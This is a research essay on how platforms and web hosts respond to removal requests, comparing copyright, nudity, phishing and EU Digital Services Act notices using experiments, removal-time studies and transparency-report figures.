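The difficulty of verifying consent is the hardest cause to separate from the effect of the law. The nudity reports gave moderators nothing to check consent against, whereas the copyright reports at least included a link to an original. In the model, this would lower q, the chance that a report is valid as far as X can judge, for the nudity reports, or raise the cost of checking them.

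But X had no sure way to verify ownership either, because a link to another copy of a picture proves very little about who owns it. The DMCA made it legally safe for X to remove the image without finding out. Under its own rule, X had to decide what to do about a claim it could not verify, and doing nothing had few consequences for X. The difficulty of proving consent therefore probably explains less of the gap than it first seems to.

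The images' small audience may also have affected the results. X may review reports about widely seen posts first, so a picture with nine views, posted by an account with a few dozen followers, could wait indefinitely. A copyright notice has the same legal force however few people have seen the post. If X does rank nudity reports this way, the experiment understates how often X acts on pictures that spread widely, which do the most damage.

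Platforms also face pressure from sources other than statutes. CIPPIC describes how Pornhub introduced a full moderation programme after a public outcry, expensive lawsuits and Visa and Mastercard's decision to stop processing its payments. Reports of child abuse material on the site fell from more than 13,000 in 2020 to three in 2021. The lawsuits make this an imperfect example of purely commercial pressure, but payment companies can threaten a site's income without a court ruling.

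### A better experiment

A stronger version of the experiment would use many more accounts with one post each, assign them to the two routes at random and send all the reports in the same week. One post per account matters because suspending an account over one image could also remove its other images. Some of the nudity reports should be as long and formal as the copyright notices, and some should include a genuine identity document, which would require consenting volunteers. Including accounts with more followers would test whether reach affects X's response. The researchers themselves suggest varying the victims' skin tone and gender, and extending the work to smaller platforms and other countries.

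The consent problem used to be hard to remove from such a test, because no US federal law required platforms to act on nudity reports. The Take It Down Act has required this since May 19, 2026. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms that month and found that X had added an option for reports under the Act.

If X still accepts nudity reports under its own rule, researchers could report the same picture under both that rule and the Act on the same day. Consent would be equally hard to verify in both cases, so faster removal under the Act would suggest that the law and the routines that come with it caused the difference. Equal treatment would be harder to interpret, because X might have started handling every nudity report as if the Act applied.

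Nobody seems to have run this test or repeated the original one. Indicator looked for forms and did not measure removals. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a November 2026 study of sexualised images that people made on X with its AI model Grok, still cites the 2024 experiment as evidence of how X handles reports. It leaves how victims report such images to future research.

The result describes one platform in 2024, before the new law. X has since declared "zero tolerance for non-consensual intimate images", according to CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*. But when the 25 nudity reports went unanswered, X was already promising permanent suspension in its rules, so the new statement is weak evidence that it now handles reports differently.

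## When the sender or the host matters more than the law

The X experiment varied the legal basis of a report but kept the platform and the senders the same. Observational studies have found that removal times vary greatly between senders and between hosts. In January 2008, hosts took down fake copies of a well-known company's web pages in about four hours on average, although no statute governed their response. Websites with child abuse images stayed up for a month, even though nearly every country had banned such images.

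Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared removal times for several kinds of illegal website. They concluded that the motivation of whoever wants the material removed matters more than any other factor, including the penalties available. If they are right, raising the penalty for ignoring reports may change little unless someone also has a good reason to send them.

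### Removal times in 2007 and 2008

Phishing sites imitate a real company to steal its customers' passwords. Those in the table below, all from January 2008, imitated two brands of one e-commerce company. Moore and Clayton collected addresses from several sources, so they could also follow sites that the company had missed. Fake escrow agents pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Mule-recruitment sites advertise jobs in which people unknowingly pass on stolen money.

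| Type of website | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on hacked machines, missed by the company | 88 | 104 | 10 |
| Phishing on free web hosts, missed by the company | 155 | 115 | 29 |
| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
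| Mule recruitment | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Online pharmacies | 82 | 1,371 | 1,404.5 |

A median of zero means that most of the sites were gone before the researchers' monitoring system could visit them. A few very long-lived sites raise some of the means. For example, half the fake escrow sites disappeared in about a day, but their mean lifetime was more than nine days.

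No country's law set out what a phishing report had to contain or the penalty for a host that ignored one. The police and courts rarely took part, and the impersonated company, the firm it hired to request removal and the host could be in three different countries. Most administrators simply recognised the page as fraud and deleted it.

People in the industry told Moore and Clayton that in 2003, when phishing was new, complaining that a site had copied a company's logo, text or even a font often worked better than reporting the phishing itself. Like the woman who reports a nude image as a copyright infringement, these senders used intellectual property law because hosts understood it.

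### Who asked for removal

A company loses money and customers' trust when criminals impersonate it, so it has a strong reason to get phishing sites removed. The sites it knew about lasted about four hours, while those it missed lasted more than four days. Later work by the same researchers found a similar pattern. CircleID (2008) reported that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the take-down company, which banks hire to get fake sites removed, did not know about them, and about two days longer when it found out late. Moore and Clayton explain in *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research* that competing take-down companies did not share their lists of phishing sites with one another.

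But this mainly shows that hosts act faster when someone tells them about a site. Sites that people were already trying to remove are a better test of motivation. Fake escrow agents don't impersonate anyone, so no company pursued them, and volunteers such as Artists Against 419 worked to remove their sites instead. The volunteers got faster as they improved their methods and gained the trust of internet providers, but they had far less money than a bank.

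Mule-recruitment sites help criminals launder money from many banks. A bank that removed one would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit, so the banks left these sites to the volunteers too. The volunteers gave the sites low priority because they saw the mules as partly to blame. Moore and Clayton found no sign that anyone was trying to remove the online pharmacies.

The pharmacies used fast-flux hosting, which spreads a site across many hacked machines and changes their addresses every few minutes. Some phishing gangs used the same technique, but their sites lasted 96 hours on average, one-fourteenth as long as the pharmacies. The hosting method therefore can't explain most of the difference.

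Two scams with the same website design come close to an experiment. In October 2007 criminals set up seven mule-recruitment sites in the name of the Draper Investment Company, a real business. All seven disappeared at about noon on October 9, after an average of 40 hours online, and the company seems to have intervened. Eight days later the design reappeared on 12 sites in the name of Cronos Investment, a company that did not exist. Those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

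The Draper sites all disappeared together, so one provider may have removed them in a single decision. Having a real victim also did not ensure quick removal. Other impersonated companies usually only posted a warning on their own websites, and for four of these companies, the average lifetime of the fake sites ranged from 237 to 721 hours.

Persistence can matter even when a host is willing to act. In a 2004 Dutch test, researchers sent copyright complaints to ten internet providers. Seven removed the material, but some had lost the first message and acted only after a reminder.

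### Why child abuse images stayed online for weeks

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, contacted British hosts directly. It said the hosts removed child abuse images within 48 hours. At one stage they were so quick that the IWF told the police first and waited two days before telling the host, to give officers time to collect evidence.

But 99.8% of the sites were on hosts outside Britain. The IWF reported those to the British police, who passed the report to police in the host's country, who then had to find the right local force. The IWF also told the local hotline if there was one. In *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, a post about the findings on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Clayton blames this chain for the delay. The IWF had told him that it was "not permitted or authorised" to ask foreign hosts to remove anything. He points out that banks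 and volunteers had no special permission either but wrote to foreign hosts anyway.

Other hotlines were just as cautious. The American hotline, which covered about half of the sites, passed reports only to its member companies. Moore and Clayton cite a 2007 report by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, in which members told internet providers about only 11% of the websites. The hotlines did not want to disturb police investigations. The police had small budgets and wanted to catch the people behind a site, which is not always the fastest way to get it offline.

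Repeated reports did not help if they kept going to the wrong place. In 2006 the IWF found a site that had been online since 1999 and had been reported to the authorities 20 times.

A penalty for ignoring reports can't influence a host that never received one. The 719-hour average therefore probably reflects how long hosts took to find out about the images more than how they responded. In Britain, where hosts faced a strict law and received reports directly, removal was fast, though the IWF is the only source for that.

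### What the law may still explain

Hosts of phishing pages still faced legal risk. Fraud is a crime, and a bank whose logo appears on a fake page has a trademark or copyright claim, so a host that knowingly left the page up could not be sure of winning in court. The phishing figures therefore show that hosts can act quickly without a specific statute, but not that they would act as quickly with full immunity.

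Moore and Clayton also describe a case in which the law does seem to matter. They write that British providers removed defamatory pages fairly promptly, but that the same material stayed up for a long time when someone republished it on an American site. The rulings in *Godfrey* and *Zeran* would produce this difference. Moore and Clayton give no measurements, and they name no examples because English courts have treated pointing people towards a libel as defamation.

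Motivation doesn't explain every difference in the table either. Volunteers were trying to remove the fake escrow sites, yet these lasted longer on average than phishing sites that the impersonated company didn't know about. One likely reason is that a fake escrow agent's site looks like that of an ordinary small business, while an administrator who finds a copy of a famous login page in a hidden folder knows at once that it is a fraud.

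The "rock-phish" gang made its sites harder to recognise by registering meaningless domain names and hiding the fake pages on other machines. Domain registrars saw nothing obviously wrong, and the Austrian registry at first refused to act. The gang's domains lasted 70 hours on average, compared with 48 or 49 hours for ordinary phishing sites, counting both known and missed sites. The comparison is rough because the gang attacked many banks, while the other figures cover only two brands.

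Moore and Clayton also had to measure removal times from different starting points, using the first sign that the site existed for phishing sites and the first report to the IWF for child abuse sites. For child abuse sites, they measured only the time to the first removal, although images reappeared on 41% of the sites within 24 weeks.

Nobody had published figures on how quickly computers that send spam are taken offline, partly because the machines keep changing their internet addresses. Such figures would have helped test whether motivated complainants are enough to get machines taken offline quickly, because the people who complain about spam are highly motivated while internet providers have little reason to act.

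In their later paper on research ethics, Moore and Clayton accept that studies of this type can have biased samples and several causes changing at once. They still prefer such studies to experiments with invented reports, which they consider usually unethical because overworked staff have to deal with the reports. Most researchers who followed that advice could not have run the X experiment.

Newer removal data doesn't always show how quickly platforms respond to reports. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) uses a European Union database in which platforms record when a user posted something and when they acted on it. The study covers all of 2024 and measures how long illegal posts stayed visible. If someone reports a post after 30 days and the platform removes it that afternoon, the delay still counts as 30 days.

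### Copyright notices about intimate images

Qiwei and colleagues measured removals under a single law in *A Law of One's Own*. In August and September 2024, they collected copyright notices about nonconsensual intimate imagery from Lumen, an archive of takedown requests at Harvard. The 1,564 notices listed 70,502 web addresses. Every day for about four weeks, the researchers checked whether each page was still online and whether Google Search still listed it. Some notices were already four weeks old at the start, so the researchers could estimate removal rates over 61 days, though they did not track any single page for that long.

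Hosts removed about 4% of the pages within 48 hours and 47% within 61 days. Google was faster, removing 10.32% of the pages from its search results within 48 hours and half within 11.37 days, according to the paper's results section. By the end of the 61 days, it had removed nearly all of them. The first version of the paper also gives the figure 11.7 inconsistently, as a number of days in the abstract and as the percentage removed within 48 hours in the introduction.

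Only 50 of the notices concerned private images. The other 1,514 were about commercial material, such as videos that performers sell on OnlyFans. Google removed 87% of the private images from its results within a week, compared with 31% of the commercial material. In a revised version published in 2025, Qiwei and colleagues report the private images separately. Google removed more than half of those pages from its results within 48 hours, while hosts removed only 5.39% in that time and took a median of more than 45 days.

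Those figures are unstable because there were few private cases. In the first version, the share of private images still online fell from 95% to 64% between the fifth and sixth days. That drop probably reflects one or two large removals, similar to how X handled each sender's copyright reports in a batch.

A more basic limitation of the host figures is that the senders addressed these notices to Google, and the researchers had no record of whether anyone had also written to the small websites that hosted the images. Some senders clearly had, including one who wrote that the platform "won't remove it" and asked Google to hide the page instead. A victim whose host removes an image at once has less reason to write to Google, so the sample probably contains too many hosts that resist removing images. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often hosts comply with a notice within two days.

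The comparison between Google and the hosts is still informative. Google certainly received the notices and eventually acted on almost all of them. It has its headquarters in the United States and needs the Section 512 safe harbor for the links it shows. Of the 13 websites that people reported most often for private images, 12 were small, although even the least popular had 1.6 million visitors a month. Ten of the 13 offered a way to send a copyright notice, but that doesn't show that anyone read the notices.

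The sender may also affect how quickly Google acts. In an article published by the American Bar Association in 2017, Google said that it resolved copyright complaints about its search results in under six hours on average. Most of the complaints came from a small group of trusted senders, such as the trade associations of the record and film industries. Six hours is far less than the 11 days that Qiwei and colleagues measured for the same company under the same statute. But Google reported its figure itself, seven years earlier, and counted the time it took to decide, while Qiwei and colleagues counted the time until pages disappeared from search results. The faster treatment of private images also shows that commercial senders don't always get a quicker answer.

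*Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) describes two studies, each of several hundred thousand complaints, in which a small fraction of senders, mainly copyright protection companies and trade associations, sent most of the notices.

Hosts differ as much as senders do. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (2018) tracked pirated films and programmes on video-hosting sites after copyright owners had complained about them. Openload and two other sites deleted more than 75% of the videos within a month, while two competitors deleted fewer than 30%. The most and least compliant sites were both in Romania, so a host's country did not determine its response. The complaints went to search engines, not to the hosts, so some of the gap may reflect which hosts the copyright owners contacted separately.

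### Piracy reports on Telegram

For *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues built software to find new piracy channels on the messaging app Telegram. In early 2026 they reported 1,101 channels to Telegram and also sent reports to 17 American production companies whose films and programmes appeared there. Each report named the title and included a screenshot, the links and an explanation of how the channel worked. Within two weeks, 524 channels had become inaccessible, and Telegram confirmed that it had acted against 309 of them.

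Fourteen of the production companies replied. Four said the extra context helped them judge which reports mattered most, while three wanted only the links in future. In the channels for which Telegram had not confirmed any action, it had removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts on copyright grounds for the companies that valued context, compared with 12.7% for those that preferred only links.

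This is a correlation, as Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not show that detailed reports work better. The researchers grouped companies by the level of detail each preferred, not by the reports Telegram received from them. A company that wants more detail may have a larger enforcement team that follows up more often, or its films may be easier to identify.

The groups also seem to be tiny. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, with a p-value below 5%. If they compared only four companies with three, there are 35 ways to form the two groups. Even if every company in one group had done better than every company in the other, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 2 in 35, or 5.7%, which is above the 5% threshold.

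Telegram was dealing with copyright complaints in both groups, so a difference in legal backing is unlikely to explain the gap. The replies also show that large companies can struggle to press their claims. Five of the 14 asked for one batch of reports a day because separate messages could overwhelm their staff.

### When liability can work

Legal liability seems most likely to change what a provider does when a court can reach the provider, the sender can pursue the claim and the provider can check the report. This is partly because, in the model of a provider's choice, the chance of liability, s, depends on whether the sender sues and wins and whether anyone can enforce the judgment.

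Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one sender in 50 sues and half of those who sue win. If courts can always enforce the judgment, s is 1%, which gives the same 1.6% threshold for acting on a report as before. If they can enforce it only one time in 100, under the same law and with the same damages, s falls to 0.01% and the threshold rises to 56%.

Some hosts arrange their business so that nobody can enforce a judgment against them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one deepfake site that appears to ignore both copyright notices and Take It Down Act requests, although another site in the study generally complies. The first site offers no formal way to request removal. Its records point to Belize, but it uses several domain registrars and keeps changing the services that direct visitors to it, so it is unclear which country's law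 applies. A heavier fine would probably have little effect on it, but a search engine that has to obey the law can still make the site's pages harder to find.

The threat of a lawsuit also weakens when senders can't afford to sue. If only one sender in 5,000 sues, s is again 0.01%, even if the host is in California and courts can always enforce their judgments. A regulator with the power to fine providers could restore some of the threat if it acts on complaints from people who can't sue.

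Being able to check a report matters most when the legal threat is weak. Even a provider that is immune from liability has a reason to act on a report that is almost certainly valid. A host that opens a fake bank page can be that sure, which may be why phishing sites disappeared so quickly without a special statute. It can rarely be as sure that a report about a nude image is valid, so removing those images depends more on the legal threat.

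## What platforms' own figures show about legal and policy reports

The European Union requires large platforms to publish figures on how they respond to reports of illegal content. These figures cover hundreds of thousands of cases, compared with 50 in the X experiment. In the first half of 2025, Facebook acted on 19% of the notices users submitted through the legally required channel for reporting illegal content. In 96% of the cases where it acted, it removed the content for breaking its own rules.

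### How the Digital Services Act handles a report

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers hosts that serve users in the EU, wherever the host is based. *Article 16* requires each host to offer an easy electronic way to report content that someone considers illegal. The person reporting explains where the content is and why they consider it illegal, and normally adds a name, an email address and a statement of good faith.

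A European host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but an Article 16 notice can end that protection, as a copyright notice can in the United States. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A fake bank page would probably be clear enough, but a disputed libel might need closer examination.

The Act requires the host to decide promptly and carefully, but sets no deadline in hours. The host must then tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

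National regulators can also appoint trusted flaggers, organisations with expertise in illegal content whose notices a platform must handle first. A platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The user or the person who reported the content can appeal to the platform, and then to an out-of-court dispute body. According to Agence Europe, users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and platforms reversed 30% of them.

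The European Commission supervises platforms with more than 45 million EU users and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It is unlikely to fine a platform over one ignored notice, so the main threat is to platforms whose whole system for handling notices is faulty. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency duties rather than unanswered reports. The breaches included a misleading blue checkmark and a poor archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

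### What platforms have to publish

In periodic transparency reports, platforms give the number of notices of illegal content they received under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the actions they took under the law and under their own terms, and the median time they took to act. The Act doesn't require a median time for ordinary reports of rule violations, so readers usually can't make the most useful comparison, which is how quickly platforms act on each kind of report. US law doesn't require platforms to publish even the Article 16 kind of figures for requests about intimate images.

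Platforms also send their statements of reasons to the Commission's public Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that each statement must give the restriction imposed, the legal or contractual grounds, whether a notice prompted the decision and whether software helped to make it. The statements contain no personal data, and outsiders can't match them to particular posts. A platform files a statement only when it restricts something, so the database omits rejected notices and can't show what share of notices succeeded.

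Agence Europe also reports the Commission's finding that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. Most of these decisions were about material the platforms had found themselves, often with software, so the figure doesn't mean that they ignored legal notices.

### Facebook and X

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025. X gives similar figures for April to September, probably in 2024. The table leaves out intellectual property, which X handles through a separate form. The X totals are sums of its figures for each country and type of complaint.

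| | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|
| Notices from users | 524,785 | about 259,000 |
| Share acted on | 15% | 35% |
| Share of actions taken under the law | 6% | 75% |

Both companies say that they check a reported post against their own rules first and consider the law only if it breaks none of them. They remove a post worldwide if it breaks their rules, but block it only in the country concerned if it is illegal without breaking them. The companies follow the same order but get nearly opposite results, probably in part because X's rules allow more. Staff rarely need to consider the law if their platform's rules already ban most of what European law bans.

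X's figures also suggest that the reporting channel affects what happens to a post. When ordinary users reported posts under X's hateful conduct rule, X removed about 3,000 and put labels that limit their reach on about 91,000. After legal notices about "illegal or harmful speech", it blocked about 50,000 posts in the relevant country and deleted about 3,000 worldwide. The legal category is broader than hateful conduct, so the two groups are not the same. Even so, most of the hateful posts that X acted on after user reports stayed up with a label, while European users usually lost access to posts that it acted on after legal notices.

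X removed about 310,000 posts after ordinary reports, compared with about 92,000 that it removed or blocked after legal notices. About 9,200 of the ordinary removals were under its rule against non-consensual nudity, so X acted on some nudity reports, probably in the same year that it ignored all 25 in the experiment by Qiwei and colleagues. The removal table doesn't give the number of nudity reports, so the share of them that led to removal could still have been very low. Through the statutory channel, X acted on about 24% of 4,897 notices about "non-consensual behaviour", a category that may include more than images.

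#### Which notices succeed

Facebook removed content after 35% of intellectual property notices, more than double its rate for defamation (16%) or privacy (14%), although all of these notices fell under the same Act. Intellectual property claims may lead to removal more often because they are easier to check, because companies send many of them, or because of habits formed under copyright law.

Meta recorded all 45,392 of those intellectual property removals as policy violations, because its terms forbid infringement. It counted none of them as legal restrictions, even though the trademark and copyright owners were making legal claims.

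Facebook removed content far more often after notices from trusted flaggers than after notices from ordinary users. It did so for 317 of the trusted flaggers' 401 notices, or 79%. Meta left another 339 trusted flagger notices out of this count because a technical problem prevented it from telling whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. None of those led to a removal. If all 339 were about Facebook, the removal rate would fall to 43%, still more than twice the rate for ordinary users. This fits the earlier evidence that who sends a notice affects whether the platform acts on it.

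#### Speed

Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices and 8.4 hours on notices from trusted flaggers, which get priority. Orders from national authorities took longer, at 16.2 hours. If the content doesn't break Meta's own rules, Meta checks whether the order is valid, which may explain some of the delay.

X's median "handle time" for illegal speech notices ranged from 0.8 hours in Slovakia to 5.6 hours in France and Hungary. In Germany, the median was 1.1 hours for speech notices and 10.4 hours for intellectual property notices. Both types of notice were based on law, so legal backing alone can't explain how quickly X handles them. X's medians aren't directly comparable with Facebook's because X can handle a notice without removing anything.

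According to Social Media Today, TikTok's median time for handling reports of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025. Users sent 56,549 of these reports, covering 30,128 pieces of content. TikTok also said that it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. The median time and the share reviewed within 24 hours are different measures, so they don't show which reporting channel was faster.

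### Errors in the figures

In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the periodic reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in this format with 630 million statements in the database for the same six months. The two sources should agree, because both describe the same decisions.

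| Platform | Actions on Article 16 notices, platform's report | Same, database | Own-initiative policy actions, platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (policy actions exclude ads) | 418,761 | 210,933 | 30.0 million |
| X | 388,095 | none | 20.9 million |
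| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 184.3 million |

For Snapchat, the database contains nearly 600 times as many notice-based actions as the company's own report. Official figures could therefore support either the claim that Snapchat mostly responds to legal notices or the claim that it hardly ever does.

X sends the database statements only about illegal content, so its 20.9 million policy actions are missing. It also doesn't label any statement as the result of an Article 16 notice. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and then filed statements a median of about 31 days after the decisions. X described nearly all of the posts as synthetic media and said that it had acted on them without automation on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. But its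 periodic report was among the best of the eight, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest the difference arises because separate teams prepare the two sets of figures.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) had already examined all 353 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and found widespread inconsistencies with their transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) identifies X as the least consistent, particularly on automation.

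The recorded grounds for a decision are also unreliable. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that they record content that breaks both the law and their rules as a policy violation. The database has a field for marking such content as also illegal, but only Snapchat used it systematically, for 28.9% of its policy-based actions. If other platforms have a similar overlap, they remove much more illegal content than the 99% figure suggests.

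### How much of this is due to the law?

Because Facebook and X check their own rules first, their figures allow a rough estimate of how often the legal channel changes the outcome. Again excluding intellectual property, Facebook restricted content on legal grounds alone after about 1% of notices. Meta says these posts broke none of its rules, so an ordinary report should have left them up. Facebook removed rule-breaking content after another 14% of notices. Some of those posts would have stayed online after an ordinary report, because nobody would have reviewed them or a reviewer would have been less careful. The legal channel therefore changed the outcome for between about 1% of notices, if none of those posts would have stayed online, and about 15%, if all of them would have.

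The same calculation for X gives a range of 26% to 35%. The lower figure is uncertain because it assumes that X's moderators apply the rules first. A moderator may instead choose to block a post in one country, even if it also breaks the rules, because that is milder than deleting it everywhere.

Neither range includes the law's influence on platforms' own rules. A platform may ban something worldwide because several countries have made it illegal, and every removal under the new rule then counts as a policy removal.

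A raw comparison of success rates would be even less reliable, because people choose which form to use. Someone with a lawyer and a strong case may go straight to the legal form, which would raise its success rate. Others may use the legal form only after the platform has rejected an ordinary report, which would lower the rate. In the model of a provider's choice, the chance that a report is valid (q) differs between the forms by an unknown amount.

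Outsiders can reduce this problem by sending the reports themselves. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) describes a monitoring exercise on illegal hate speech in which 41 reporters from across the EU submitted 3,356 notices. In such an exercise, the number and origin of the notices are known from the start. To isolate the effect of the law, the monitors would also have to report similar posts through the ordinary channel.

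### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Reports under an earlier German law had already shown how much the design of a form can affect these figures. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal content within seven days. Systematic failure could bring a fine of up to €50 million. The DSA has since replaced most of the law.

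In the first half of 2018, YouTube received complaints about 214,827 items under the law and removed 27% of them. Twitter received 264,818 complaints and acted on 11%. Facebook received complaints about 1,704 items and removed 362, or 21%. Facebook's count was so much lower because it put the legal complaint on a separate form that was hard to find, while YouTube and Twitter built it into their ordinary reporting menus.

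In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures on complaints about illegal content. The office said Facebook had counted complaints from the special form but left out many that users had made through the ordinary channel.

All three companies rejected most complaints, which is evidence against the fear that providers would delete whatever anyone reported. They may still have removed too much, because the companies' reports contained no independent check of which complaints were justified. If only 5% were, a provider that removed content in response to 27% of complaints would have deleted a lot of lawful speech.

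The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared German Twitter users with Austrian ones, who were not subject to the law, and found that hateful language about migration became somewhat less intense in Germany. Their comparison is better evidence of the law's effect than the platforms' reports, but it can't fully separate deleted posts from posts that people decided not to write.

A 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, looked at comments that had disappeared from German Facebook pages and YouTube channels. Its legal reviewers judged about 99% of them lawful. But platforms may lawfully ban spam and insults, and a page's owner or the commenter could have deleted some of the comments. The report also had no comparable sample from before the law, so it can't show how many of these deletions the law caused.

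### The Commission's case against Meta's reporting forms

Facebook's reporting forms drew criticism again under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024, and published preliminary findings in October 2025. As Weatherbed reported for The Verge, it found that Facebook and Instagram made flagging illegal content confusing and appeared to use "dark patterns", or deceptive interface designs. It also objected that users could not properly explain in their appeals why they disagreed with a decision. Meta denied any breach and told The Irish Times that it had already changed its reporting and appeals tools to meet the law (*EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025).

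The case ended in a settlement. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta can now be fined if it breaks them, but it has not had to pay anything for the old forms.

According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach Meta's form for illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will be able to choose a common category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in some details for logged-in users. It will also remove messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

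On December 3, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One of its complaints is that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting the advertisements they spotted. This finding is also preliminary, and Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

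The old forms make Facebook's 2025 figures harder to interpret. People who clicked up to 20 times to report a post were probably more determined than most users, and may have had a better case. Many others must have given up or used the ordinary report button, and Facebook would not count complaints made through that button as Article 16 notices.

Meta also has to separate reports of illegal content clearly from reports under its own terms, which should make its later figures more useful. If the new forms bring in many more notices by summer 2027 and a smaller share succeed, the most likely explanation will be that less determined people have started using the legal channel. The DSA's penalties will not have changed, so a lower success rate would not show that Meta was taking the law less seriously.

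## False notices and the removal of lawful material

A provider that acts on most reports may be taking valid complaints seriously or removing whatever people complain about. Platforms' published figures rarely show which it is doing, because outsiders can't check whether the reports were valid. Researchers have therefore interviewed providers, read samples of notices, and sent providers false complaints about texts that anyone may copy.

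In the model of a provider's choice, a provider facing copyright damages removes material without checking it because a wrong removal does the provider little harm. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined whether American providers behave this way, using confidential surveys of and interviews with nearly three dozen providers and notice senders.

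Most providers said they removed material when unsure about a claim, and four reported removing everything they received notices about. One provider with a review board for borderline cases described each refusal as "betting the company". A wrong refusal could make it liable for heavy damages, whereas providers' terms of service often limit users' claims over wrongful removals.

But many providers did check the notices they received. Most received few enough for staff to read them, and one large company had up to 15 people look at a difficult request. Sites that depended on loyal users were more willing to resist, since wrong removals could drive those users away. One small team asked senders to withdraw notices against material that looked lawful, but removed the material if they refused. In Germany, large platforms rejected most complaints under the Network Enforcement Act despite the threat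 of fines.

Nearly every provider also described people using notices to harass competitors, silence critics or settle personal disputes. Portraying senders as careless helps providers argue against stricter duties, and their stories can't show how common such notices are.

### How many notices are questionable

Urban and colleagues studied removal requests in the Lumen archive, which held more than 108 million from six months of 2013. Google's web search had received 99.8% of them. Law students read a random sample of 1,826 requests, all apparently sent by automated systems, and the researchers judged 28.4% questionable.

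In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. For example, the British record industry's trade association asked Google to remove a song by Usher but gave a link to the film *House of Usher*. About 15% did not clearly identify the work or the material. In 7.3%, the material may have been fair use under the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism.

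A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Urban and colleagues found 70.2% of these questionable. One person had sent more than half of them, and all of hers were probably invalid because her complaints were not about copyright. Without her requests, 36.8% were questionable. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a later peer-reviewed version, gives rates of 31% and 70% for the two full samples.

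The 28.4% figure probably overstates the threat to lawful material, because a questionable notice can still point to a pirated film. About two-thirds of the web-search requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where a request that names the wrong song may lead to the removal of another pirated song. On the other hand, the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when a page had already disappeared, as it had in 26% of cases. Even the 4.2% of plain mismatches would amount to about 4.5 million requests across the archive.

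Google's overall removal rate was 97.5%, according to *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015). If that rate applied to the web-search sample, Google granted at least 91% of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. Google was more selective about images, removing 58.8% of the links, according to *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* (Fiala and Husovec, 2018). By the same arithmetic, it granted at least 41% of the questionable image requests.

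#### The critics' objections

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a post on a university copyright blog, objects that almost all the notices Urban and colleagues studied went to Google, which helped to pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed the funding and said Google had no control over the work. They accepted that the notices' characteristics "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". Google received far more notices than other companies and had special tools for sending them in bulk, so a small web host might see a very different mix.

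The post also criticizes the researchers for counting clerical errors together with abuse, and for labelling material as possible fair use without a full legal analysis. Both points make the headline figure less reliable. The researchers also drew conclusions about people whose material was removed, but they did not interview any of those people or any small copyright owners who had sent notices.

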